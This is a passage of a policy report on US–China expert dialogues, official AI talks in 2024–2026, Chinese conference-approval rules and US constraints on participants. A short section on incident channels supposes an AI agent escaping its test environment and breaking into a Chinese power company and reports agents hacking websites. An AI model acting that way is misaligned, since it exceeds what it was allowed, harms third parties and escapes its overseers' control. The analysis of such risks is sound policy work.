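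After the dialogue had stalled, academics and researchers from the two countries met in Beijing in autumn 2019 without officials. The reviewers noticed that the Chinese participants made "concerted and coordinated comments" about American military activities. Removing the officials evidently did not make everyone speak independently, although one meeting during a bad period in relations proves little.

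### What each side learned

The reviewers describe what the two sides told each other on several subjects. Four of them show how specific the exchanges became:

| Subject | What the Americans learned | What the Chinese heard in reply |
|---|---|---|
| China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first | Beijing had debated whether the pledge could survive an attack on its nuclear forces, and had kept it | Washington gives such pledges little weight because nobody can verify them |
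| Retaliation | China would respond to an attack on its nuclear forces with everything it had, and would aim at cities | Senior Americans privately accepted that China could hit their country, but no president could say so |
| Attacks on satellites | Chinese participants expected the United States to back down if it lost its satellites | An attack on satellites could escalate a war and might even bring a nuclear response |
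| Missile defence | China might build more missiles if it thought American defences could stop its retaliation | American missile defences in South Korea had technical limits, which the Chinese participants still distrusted |

The satellite exchange may have been the most valuable. A Chinese commander who believed that destroying satellites would end a war could have started a much larger one. The Chinese participants seemed incredulous at the American answer, and the two sides then took the subject more seriously. Scientists could have explained the same danger, but American officials could speak with more authority about how their government might respond.

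Santoro and Gromoll call the dialogue "win-win". The Americans shared more information than the Chinese participants did, though China could have found most of it in published documents. The Americans had few other ways to learn what the Chinese participants told them. China stayed silent throughout on the size of its arsenal. The two sides needed four to five years to reach a common understanding of basic terms. For example, the Chinese word for "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so an American who wanted to strengthen deterrence alarmed the Chinese participants.

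The talks improved the participants' understanding, and American officials received regular reports on them. The review doesn't identify any weapons programme or policy that either government changed as a result, so there is weaker evidence that the talks influenced the governments than that participants spoke candidly.

### Whether the dialogue replaced official talks

Washington's main purpose had been to prepare for Track 1 talks on nuclear weapons, but no sustained talks took place while the dialogue lasted. The two presidents committed to talks at a 2006 summit, but their governments did not follow through. After another summit in 2013, many Chinese participants promised to recommend official talks, but Beijing continued to refuse. One participant said that Beijing "was not listening to us". Beijing's decision did not change even though the dialogue included officials and partner institutes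 tied to the army and foreign ministry.

Chinese participants said that China refused official talks because it had far fewer weapons, expected the Americans to demand details of its forces, and did not want nuclear weapons to dominate relations as they had between Washington and Moscow. After repeated American requests, they added that official talks were unnecessary because a regular and successful Track 1.5 dialogue already existed.

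A real case supports the objection that Track 1.5 can become a substitute for Track 1. Beijing turned down an official technical briefing on THAAD, the missile defence system that the United States planned to deploy in South Korea. Chinese participants then received a briefing at the Track 1.5 dialogue and asked detailed questions. Beijing had also declined an official briefing on American nuclear policy in 2010. The reviewers think it was confident of getting the information elsewhere.

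But the dialogue probably wasn't the main reason for the refusal. China had raised other objections before it began to praise Track 1.5 as sufficient, and it did not join official talks after the dialogue ended. When the review appeared in November 2020, the two countries had no nuclear dialogue at all. The pandemic and worsening relations make this an imperfect test. Still, Track 1.5 most likely made refusing easier and gave Beijing a polite excuse for a refusal it would have made anyway.

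In 2019 the American side decided to suspend the dialogue because China still refused official talks, had failed to host the Beijing rounds in 2018 and 2019, and had sent less senior participants to the latest meetings in Hawaii. The Chinese side did not meet the sponsor's March 2020 deadline to reschedule. The suspension followed through on a warning that Washington had given for years, but it ended what the reviewers call virtually "the only game in town" for discussing nuclear strategy with China.

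A dialogue among scientists alone is less useful as a substitute for official talks, because it can't provide an authoritative briefing on government policy. A convenor who includes officials could reduce the danger of replacing official talks by leaving such briefings to those talks, but the dialogue would then lose some of the information that makes officials worth inviting.

### Where AI differs

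Governments owned the nuclear weapons, and the people who built them worked for the state or under its control. An American official could explain his country's nuclear policy, and a Soviet scientist who ran an atomic institute knew what the institute could do. But companies hold much of the comparable knowledge about AI. A serving official may know less about an unreleased model than a company engineer at the same meeting, so her presence adds less to the discussion than it would have in Hawaii.

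Leaving officials out also does less to protect candour when the sensitive information belongs to participants' employers. Guest and colleagues warn that institutions may not let their people attend if they fear rivals will learn how to build more powerful systems. They suggest focusing on conceptual questions and setting rules against sharing technical specifics. Those rules would make it easier to get a company's permission, but would also keep out some evidence that could settle a disagreement about risk.

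Decisions about AI would also be made differently. Kennedy and Khrushchev could stop their countries' nuclear tests because their governments ran the tests. A president who accepted a red line for AI would still need laws or agreements that bind companies, and the companies might object to terms that officials at a dialogue had found reasonable. An adviser like Wiesner would therefore need colleagues who could do the same work inside the AI laboratories.

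The largest difference between the nuclear and AI dialogues may be how much time they have. Chinese and American nuclear experts needed three to five years to get past their talking points, while the IDAIS signatories in London expected new cyberattack capabilities within a year. Organizers of a new AI dialogue with officials could save some of that time by inviting scientists who already know one another from earlier meetings and including the same few officials each time.

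## Official US–China talks on AI since 2024 and the place of scientists in them

The US–China nuclear dialogue ran for fifteen years without leading to the sustained official talks that Washington wanted. On AI, the two governments have held official talks at least twice, in Geneva in May 2024 and in the United States in September 2026. The delegates could speak for their states, but those in Geneva, at least, had little technical expertise. Governments could fill that gap by bringing scientists into official talks as advisers, instead of having officials join the scientists' meetings.

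### Geneva and the two-year gap

The National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security led the American delegation in Geneva, together with the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese Foreign Ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania, although it also has one for arms control. These details come from *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which the Asia Society, co-convenor of the Track 1.5 Dialogue, published before the 2026 talks began. China's choice of department suggests that it saw the meeting more as part of managing relations with the United States than as a technical negotiation.

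Hass, of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, blamed the poor result on the two sides' different expectations about the agenda. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who has researched AI safety talks at the Centre for the Governance of AI, writes that earlier US–China talks had similar problems, turning into "energetic airings of grievances" or going off course over unrelated issues.

The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years, apart from the presidents' nuclear statement of November 2024, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The Asia Society says the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American president primarily because generalists ran it, rather than institutions with technical capacity and authority over advanced models. That explanation is incomplete because the channel had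 stalled before Trump took office. The Biden administration had eight months after Geneva to hold a second round and did not.

Technical institutions also face political pressure. The US government's main body for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), survived the change of administration under a new name. But in April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI might have kept a dialogue going when diplomats could not, but it would have needed more political protection than it has had.

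### The revival of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed the agreement the following week, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

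The first round took place in September, during consultations on trade. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also handles trade negotiations with Washington, led the Chinese side, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. A Xinhua report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Chinese accounts had used the same three adjectives for the Track 1.5 Dialogue, so the wording does not show whether officials speak more freely among themselves.

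Later that month the presidents met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next one in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that the two governments described these agreements in similar terms, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

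The announcements did not specify what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in that uses AI or a market crash. The answer greatly affects who should staff the channel.

If an AI agent from an American laboratory escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would want to know within hours whether anyone had ordered the attack. American officials could not answer until the laboratory's engineers had read the agent's logs, and the Chinese officials would need their own experts to judge whether the engineers' explanation was credible. Such an incident is plausible, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

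The channel might fail when relations are bad, even with experts on call. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

On 12 May, before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue called for a way to communicate about AI incidents. She warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her proposal may be an example of an idea moving from Track 2 to government, but crisis lines are a standard remedy, and no official is known to have credited her or the dialogue.

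### The November round

In 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary account with ties to the state broadcaster set out what the next round might cover. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side had told the account that time was very short in September, so the governments planned to take up specific problems in November. The account suggested three:

- The two sides would work out how to grade AI risks, including which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control.
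- They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a country fails to report one.
- They would place AI governance in a wider framework in which more countries have a say.

Bessent named a different priority and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. His topic and the first two on the Chinese list require technical knowledge. Trade negotiators can agree to report a serious loss of control, but they need specialists to describe what one looks like in a model's behaviour.

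The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and to forbid AI from taking "major military actions" autonomously, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Such an agreement would go well beyond the two countries' earlier statement on nuclear weapons and come close to what the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed about military AI by April 2024. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains it. Without a written statement, other officials cannot tell which actions are "major" or whether Beijing would describe the understanding the same way.

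UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next AI round and reported that the two teams were still working out the participants and topics. Gilad Abiri's 24 November commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still treated the round as planned. It is unclear whether the round took place. No account of it or list of participants seems to be public, so it is also unclear whether scientists attended. Nor is it clear whether scientists attended the September round, for which UDN names only Bessent and He.

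The dialogue is vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua had suggested in May that the governments discuss chip exports separately, to improve the atmosphere for AI, but Bessent and He are responsible for both. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips under a rule that Bessent's department helped write, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. However, both men have direct access to their presidents, which the officials in Geneva probably lacked.

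### What former negotiators consider feasible

Before the September summit, Kimmel polled two groups about what official talks on AI safety could achieve. The first group was experts who had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and the second was people working on AI safety in Track 2 dialogues. He asked both groups to rate twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that a dialogue between the governments could make meaningful progress) and for value (the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

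The former negotiators and the Track 2 group broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about what was possible. The former negotiators rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which the governments had already reached an agreement, and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and also considered them more urgent.

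When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics came out ahead:

- limiting the help that AI models could give to people who want chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on the models themselves
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

He explains the first three by saying that experts can discuss them technically and that the two governments' interests generally align. He contrasts them with "Plan A", a proposal for the United States and China to declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He argues that China may see such a deal as a covert way to contain it, and is reluctant to accept the openness that arms control requires.

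The poll measures opinion, and the two groups had different reasons for their answers. The negotiators had watched talks collapse after unrelated crises and had seen a 2015 agreement against the theft of trade secrets fail, partly because it depended on each side's intent and neither trusted the other to judge it. Track 2 participants probably joined because they expected cooperation to work. The negotiators have more relevant experience, but it comes mostly from other subjects and from a time when AI seemed less dangerous to both governments. Their estimates could be too low if a serious incident changes what leaders will accept.

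The gap between the groups supports one argument for including officials, that scientists need someone to tell them what is feasible. But the pessimists in this poll were former negotiators, so a dialogue could get the same warning by inviting two or three of them, without including any serving officials. The scientists may also need the warning less than the poll suggests, because five months earlier the IDAIS group in London had concentrated on cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors, topics that overlap heavily with Kimmel's list.

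Kimmel also reports that Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and Western AI safety researchers, counted 12 Track 2 dialogues between China and the West. Some may have invited official observers, as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue did. Experts kept talking while the governments did not, but the freeze still lasted two years, which suggests that more meetings alone will not restart official talks.

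### Scientists as advisers to official talks

The Asia Society argues that in both governments, the people who know how to evaluate advanced AI models often lack power over policy, while the people who have that power don't have the specialised knowledge. It calls this an "expertise-authority gap".

CAISI has the most expertise in testing AI models within the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate their models, but it cannot stop a release. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested whether Anthropic's models could aid nuclear proliferation. The Treasury leads the talks with China, but it has traditionally played little part in AI policy and has few staff for the task.

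China's Foreign Ministry represents the country in international AI talks but lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI. It depends heavily on outside experts, including those at a Tsinghua institute whose honorary dean is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutes. The network doesn't test models itself, but several members do.

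A Chinese diplomat who attends a scientists' dialogue can report on the meeting but cannot tell the internet regulator or the security services to act on it. An American diplomat would face much the same problem with the Treasury and the White House. Including an official raises the chance of government action, *q*, only if she can reach the people who decide, and on AI it is hard to know in advance who they are.

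Scientific advisers would help during the talks themselves. If negotiators were discussing a threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release untested, a scientist could explain which tests measure the danger and how a developer might manipulate them. The negotiators could then change the wording in the same meeting. Scientists who write a statement in Venice or London can't help in this way, because they don't know which sentence the governments will be arguing about six months later.

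The Asia Society identifies several Chinese scientists who could fill this role, including Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi of IDAIS and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. None has formal negotiating authority, but the society considers people like them most likely to provide the expertise and trust that an official channel will need. It plans to watch whether the Chinese team includes Zeng, as a sign of Beijing's approach. It says American officials have not yet engaged seriously with these researchers, even at international meetings that both attended.

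Kimmel agrees that governments need outside expertise but wants them to keep control of the decisions. He suggests starting with a request for public comments, as Washington did when it set up a trade board with China in 2026. Governments could ask companies and researchers which safety work would fail without the other country's participation, and what early signs of danger to look for in open-weight models. This would cost little and commit no one to anything. It would also bring in suggestions from people neither government would invite.

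Several costs could make the use of scientific advisers disappointing:

- **Independence.** A scientist who advises a delegation works from its instructions. She can correct a technical error in private but can hardly tell the other side that her own government's position is reckless.
- **Selection.** Governments would choose the advisers. The White House removed CAISI's head over a former employer, and Washington has placed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, which would make its researchers awkward guests.
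- **Secrecy.** An American executive order of June 2026 created a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of advanced models. An adviser who knows the thresholds could not reveal them to Chinese colleagues, although thresholds may be what the two sides most need to compare.
- **Suspicion about access.** Chinese researchers argue that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system. In Washington the same request can look like an attempt to obtain American technology.
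- **Company interests.** The deepest knowledge lies in small teams at the leading laboratories. An engineer from one of them would advise on rules for his own employer and its competitors.

Some of these problems would affect the scientists' dialogues as well. If Zeng joined the Chinese delegation and then came to an IDAIS meeting, other participants might treat his remarks as signals from Beijing. The meeting would still count as Track 2, but it would lose some of the benefit of being unofficial. A government could avoid this by sending different scientists to the official talks and the dialogues, but it would then lose the chief advantage of an adviser like Wiesner, who attended Pugwash while advising the president.

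Using advisers therefore seems a better way to improve the technical content of an agreement that governments already want than seating officials in scientist dialogues, but advisers are a poor source of ideas that governments would rather not discuss. The Asia Society expects one to two years of work before the form of the official process is settled, and hopes it will combine technical channels between expert bodies with political oversight.

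### Whether an official channel changes the choice

A working official dialogue gives scientists specific officials to send their statements to. In 2025 the organisers of a Track 2 meeting could not easily have identified the American official responsible for AI talks with China. Since September 2026 they have been able to send a proposal on incident reporting to Bessent's and He's teams and ask for a reply before the next round. If that works, dialogues without officials would benefit most from the official channel.

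An official channel can weaken the case for including officials in scientist dialogues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments have a 3% chance of acting on a text if scientists write it alone and a 6% chance if officials take part. Including officials doubles the chance, so it is worthwhile as long as the text loses less than half its strength. Now suppose that an official channel adds five percentage points to both chances, making them 8% and 11%. Including officials then multiplies the chance by only about 1.4, so it is worthwhile only if the text loses less than 27% of its strength.

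The result reverses if the official who attends also belongs to her country's delegation. She could put the scientists' proposal on the agenda herself, which might raise the second probability to 24%, three times the 8% for scientists alone. Including her would then be worthwhile even if it weakened the text by almost two-thirds. The channel therefore makes delegation members more useful to include and other diplomats less so.

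Officials who negotiate on AI may now be easier to invite. Kimmel expects public support from the two presidents to give officials political cover for practical work, and a negotiator preparing for the next round has a professional reason to hear from scientists. Beijing used Track 1.5 meetings on nuclear weapons as an excuse to refuse official talks, but it would find that harder on AI, where official talks already exist. However, a negotiator has more to lose from a careless remark than an official with no part in the talks, so her ministry might let her listen but not speak.

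The official channel may also not last. Kimmel notes that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, such as wanting an announcement for a summit or an image of responsibility. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A scientists' dialogue that relied on serving officials could lose them in the same quarrel that ended the official talks. A convenor who wants to take advantage of the official channel could invite negotiators to a separate session after the scientists have finished drafting, and leave the funding, chairing and drafting to people who could continue without the negotiators.

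## State approval in China and constraints on Western convenors

Governments can shape a dialogue without hearing its discussions, even when the convenor keeps negotiators out of the funding, chairing and drafting. An international meeting at a Chinese university needs approval from the Ministry of Education or the State Council, China's cabinet, whether or not any official attends. American scholars can hold a meeting without permission, but they face a law against private diplomacy and critics who distrust contact with China. The Pentagon also decides which events its staff may attend.

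### The Chinese hosts and their ties to the state

A host institution applies for permission, helps foreign guests get visas and reports on the meeting afterwards. The hosts of AI dialogues in China differ in how close they are to the state.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the 2024 IDAIS meeting, is one of the Chinese institutions closest to the state. Guest and colleagues call it a "quasi-government organization" and say it arguably has no American equivalent. It depends on public money and builds the kind of models that the Beijing red lines would restrict.

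The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the 2025 meeting. Andrew Yao, an IDAIS convenor, founded the institute, so a convenor was also in effect a host. The laboratory works more visibly with officials. At the World AI Conference that month, it organised a session on scientific frontiers with a district government, and a vice minister of science and technology spoke. The laboratory also wrote a framework for managing severe AI risks and tested 18 models against it, so it could contribute technical knowledge as well as a venue.

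Tsinghua is a public university, and several of its institutes take part in AI dialogues. One of them, CISS, runs the talks with Brookings. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, signed the Shanghai statement. So did Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing.

The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris. That July an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed this before, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *Special Edition*. A vice mayor of Shanghai opened the association's first major event, a public session at the World AI Conference. Organisers released updated safety commitments there, signed by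 22 Chinese companies. The companies committed to take part in global dialogues on AI safety, and an employee could cite this when asking to attend one.

### What a university must submit

The Ministry of Education issued implementing rules for international conferences in 2006, and Changzhou University's conference rules, written in 2024 or later, still cite them. An undated text on the China University of Mining and Technology's website, with almost the same title as the 2006 rules, bars universities from approving international meetings themselves. The ministry decides on ordinary meetings, including bilateral ones, and the State Council decides on major ones.

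Tsinghua's approval procedure has the fullest account of what organisers must do. They submit the agenda, funding sources, and a list of participants with their employers and posts. They also declare whether the meeting touches on secrets, sensitive issues or Taiwan, and whether it involves an overseas organisation. The department's heads of foreign affairs and secrecy check the application. The university's international office then reviews it, consults other offices such as the propaganda department if necessary, and sends it to the higher authority.

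Organisers may not announce or promise a meeting until the state approves it. They must apply at least three months before the announcement, or four if the meeting is major or sensitive. After approval they may not, in principle, change its name, theme, size, place or date. These deadlines make it hard to call a meeting quickly when a new model shows a dangerous ability.

The organisers also sign a secrecy pledge to review the papers and participants, monitor what speakers say, and promptly report any leak or sensitive content to the university. If the subject is sensitive, Chinese speakers need a certificate from their employer that their papers contain nothing secret or sensitive. Somebody at a Tsinghua meeting therefore has a written duty to listen and report, whether or not an official attends, similar to what the Soviet translator at Pugwash did secretly for the KGB.

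Under Peking University's rules of September 2022, the party secretary of the department reviews each application for academic content, ideology and secrecy. The university's propaganda department must also sign before the application goes to the ministry. Rules from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, an older procedure from Peking University's School of International Studies and a Peking University application guide add further conditions. Some depend on who comes:

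| Who or what is at the meeting | What the rules add | Where the rule appears |
|---|---|---|
| A serving or former foreign vice minister, or anyone more senior | The meeting counts as major | Tsinghua |
| A serving foreign minister of full rank, or a former head of state or government | The State Council must approve, and the host must file a plan a year ahead | Shanghai Jiao Tong |
| Serving foreign officials, military personnel or ambassadors | The host should not invite them in principle, and needs separate permission for exceptions | School of International Studies |
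| Members of American or European legislatures, or a sensitive subject | The Education Ministry must consult the Foreign Ministry or another ministry in writing | China University of Mining and Technology |
| Fewer than 30 foreign guests at a meeting on natural science or technology | The host can skip the annual plan but still needs approval | Peking University guide |

Under these rules, inviting foreign officials to a meeting on a Chinese campus brings more Chinese state involvement, including closer scrutiny of everyone else's attendance. Inviting former officials instead may not avoid this. Mary Robinson, who signed the IDAIS statement in Venice, would make a meeting at Tsinghua count as major because she is a former head of state. A former American under secretary might do the same, depending on how the university ranks the post.

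Chinese officials below national leaders do not trigger these thresholds, so a university can add a Chinese official more easily than an American one. A Track 1.5 meeting on a Chinese campus is therefore likely to include officials from only one side, as the China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue probably did.

The conference rules apply only in mainland China, so the meetings in Venice and London did not need this approval. But participants from the party-state may still need the party's permission to meet abroad, and Tsinghua's pledge forbids discussing state secrets in any venue the foreign side provides.

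### What the rules leave unproven

No source shows that Chinese officials approved, changed or blocked a sentence in any AI safety statement. The university rules are documented, but their effect on a particular text has to be inferred.

Tsinghua's procedure covers speakers, papers and the agenda but does not mention consensus statements. If scientists drafted one during the meeting, the authorities might first see it in the report that the organisers file afterwards. Peking University gives organisers two months to submit this report, with a summary of results of up to 800 characters. Approval can influence a statement even if no one in government reads a draft, because it determines who is there to write it.

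It is also unclear whether these rules applied to the IDAIS meetings in China, because the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are not universities and may answer to other authorities. Learned societies also need approval. Under a 2023 notice from the China Association for Science and Technology, they must apply at least a month ahead, and their leaders must decide on the application collectively. But the notice does not show who approved the IDAIS meetings, if anyone did.

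Senior officials met the scientists around both meetings, so the authorities must have known about the meetings and at least allowed them. This does not show that officials edited the texts. The host's wish to get permission for future meetings is more likely to have influenced them. At Peking University, a late report counts against the organiser's next application, and an embarrassing statement presumably could too. A host who expected trouble might advise the drafters to drop a sentence, and no document would record the advice.

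An approval letter that set conditions for a statement would be good evidence of vetting, as would a draft with a ministry's comments. Interviews with drafters who have since left China might be easier to get.

### Ideas that travel with the participants

The ties that let the Chinese state control participants also give those participants access to officials. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describing a Track 2 dialogue on scholarly exchange, notes that delegations typically have their governments' approval and that officials often listen to them afterwards.

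In 2023, a group led by Yu Tiejun of Peking University attended a three-day conference at a Washington think tank. Zhuang reported in *China-US relations*, for the South China Morning Post, that after the Chinese scholars returned home, the head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania met the American delegation in Beijing. The same department represented China at the Geneva talks on AI a year later. The scholars got access to a relevant official even though he did not take part in their conference.

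Some Chinese scientists have access to much more senior officials. Zheng Nanning, a former university president, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, he warned at the World AI Conference that AI systems in charge of their own training could exceed human control. According to *Special Edition*, he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of the most advanced AI. There is no evidence that a dialogue prompted his warning, but a foreign scientist who convinced someone like Zheng would have little need to also convince a deputy director from a ministry.

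The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is another possible route, because it advises on policy and helps set standards. Two of its staff signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. Within days, its head, Yu Xiaohui, warned publicly that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The timing suggests that IDAIS may have influenced him, but the Shanghai statement was mainly about deception and loss of control. The academy had also been working on safety commitments with companies for months, so Yu may have reached his view independently.

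In a July 2026 speech, Xi made his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies doubts that he meant exactly what AI safety researchers mean by the term. An essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal used a broader idea of human control that included preserving human judgment and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thinks Chinese leaders took safety more seriously because their companies' models were catching up with American ones. She adds that they now have more reason to show they share the concerns of people such as the 200 or more researchers and former leaders who signed a 2025 call for AI red lines.

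If Lu is right, scientists' public statements may affect Chinese policy by changing what foreign audiences expect of China, even if nobody in Beijing adopts a specific proposal. This could happen whether or not officials attend a dialogue or Chinese participants report back from one.

A convenor who looks for Chinese participants with more independence from the state may get franker discussion but fewer people who can reach the leadership. Inviting both kinds of participant would help, although the independent ones would then have to speak in front of colleagues who report to the state.

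### Private talks and American law

The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for American citizens to deal with a foreign government without US authority to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. The maximum prison sentence is three years. Prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under it, both in the nineteenth century, and no convictions.

The Act concerns contact with a foreign government and its officers or agents, so including foreign officials brings a dialogue somewhat closer to what the Act covers. A conversation with a Chinese professor normally falls outside it, though an accuser could argue that a researcher at a state institute acts for the government. Scientists who present red lines to senior Chinese officials are dealing with the government directly, but asking every country to prohibit dangerous AI systems is not obviously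 an attempt to influence a dispute with the United States. An American who advised the Chinese government on how to resist chip controls would run a greater risk.

For most scientists, the likelier harm is to their reputation. Guest and colleagues suggest several precautions against the charge of unauthorised diplomacy:

- Facilitators should make clear that participants represent only themselves.
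- They should keep the discussion on AI and away from wider relations between the countries.
- Convenors should invite people from third countries, so that the event looks less like a negotiation between rivals.
- Participants should include people with hawkish as well as friendly views of the other side.

The distinction between a private visitor and a government representative can be fine, as a trip to China by three Americans in April 2026 shows. Steven Kelly had served on the National Security Council staff, Mark Beall had directed AI strategy at a Pentagon centre, and Karson Elmgren was a researcher who had worked at OpenAI. They discussed loss of control over AI at forums in Shanghai and Beijing, and met Chinese officials and others on the side. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) wrote that they went "not as government representatives" but also that they "made the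 American case". They cited the Trump administration's own interest in AI risks as a sign that such contact served the country. Publishing an account of the trip made it harder for critics to call it secret diplomacy.

Other researchers may decide the contact is not worth the trouble. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that American scholars increasingly hesitate to join exchanges with China for fear of stigma, and that federal funding for research on it has fallen. If fewer people take part, convenors may have to rely on the same small group of enthusiasts, whom critics could dismiss more easily.

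The choice of funder can create suspicion in both the United States and China. Guest and colleagues advise convenors to seek non-partisan funding so that the dialogue does not seem to favour either side. A grant from either government could make the dialogue look like an instrument of policy, and money from an AI company could make it look like lobbying. Convenors also can't hide the funder's identity from the Chinese authorities, because applicants at Tsinghua must name sponsors and describe any overseas non-governmental organisation (NGO) that takes part or provides funding.

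Because of China's 2017 law on foreign NGOs, organisers at Tsinghua must also file a foreign NGO's participation before a meeting and give the university proof two to three weeks ahead. China Focus' *Trying Times for Track II Diplomacy* argues that the law has greatly raised the costs and risks for foreign organisations that want to hold dialogues in China, and that such pressures make independence from governments very hard to achieve.

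### The Pentagon's limits on attendance

Western convenors who want serving officials at a dialogue also need those officials' employers to agree. In July 2025, the Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum and began reviewing its participation in all think-tank events. *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events* (Bertuca, 2025) quoted the Pentagon's chief spokesman as promising "a thorough vetting of every event where defense officials are invited to participate". The review considered whether the organisers' politics aligned with the administration's. Fox News then reported that the Pentagon had suspended participation until further notice. *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (Axios, 2025) interpreted the decision as a sign that the administration distrusted outside experts.

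Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later signed a more detailed memo that set conditions staff must meet before they get approval to attend or speak at events, according to Harici's *Pentagon tightens rules for officials speaking at think tank events*, which relies on a report by Politico. The memo covered all events that the US government did not organise, but did not list any banned ones.

The Pentagon has not publicly announced an end to the suspension, but the later memo suggests that case-by-case approval replaced the general ban. Slayton (2026) reports in *Pentagon moves to limit social activities with Canadian troops* that Hegseth signed a classified memo in November 2026 limiting attendance at conferences and think-tank events with Canadian personnel. Senator Mike Rounds said it was meant to reduce informal activity "without permission". The department is unlikely to be more relaxed about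 a private dialogue with Chinese experts than about contact with an ally.

The 2025 reports mainly cover public events, so it is unclear how the Pentagon treats closed dialogues. A convenor would be wise to assume that these need approval too. The Pentagon researcher who helped moderate a Brookings–Tsinghua session in 2024 might now have to show that the think tank and the event were acceptable.

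For AI dialogues, the restriction matters most when the subject is military. A convenor could still invite staff from the Treasury or from the departments that test AI models. But if only politically acceptable organisations can get Pentagon officials to attend, some convenors may soften their criticism of the administration to qualify.

Both governments vet participants, but China's vetting covers more. A Chinese ministry must approve a university's whole meeting, including the professors, and the university cannot hold it if approval is refused. The Pentagon controls only its own employees, so an American convenor can still hold a meeting if the Pentagon official cannot attend.

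### How talks can leak sensitive knowledge

Governments and companies also worry about what their people might reveal. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes two dangers. One is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. The other is unintended capabilities disclosure, which means revealing how capable a country's AI systems are when its government wants that kept secret.

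Safety research can contribute to proliferation because some techniques make a model more useful as well as safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, helps to stop harmful behaviour but also makes the model better at following instructions. A scientist who explained an unpublished improvement to a foreign colleague could help a rival build a better weapon.

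Participants can disclose information without revealing specific figures. Chinese participants might conclude that an American laboratory had seen a model make progress in biology if their American colleagues kept returning to the danger of AI-designed bioweapons, or if they heard that a company had suddenly tightened its security. Even if this inference were wrong, it could affect what they tell their government.

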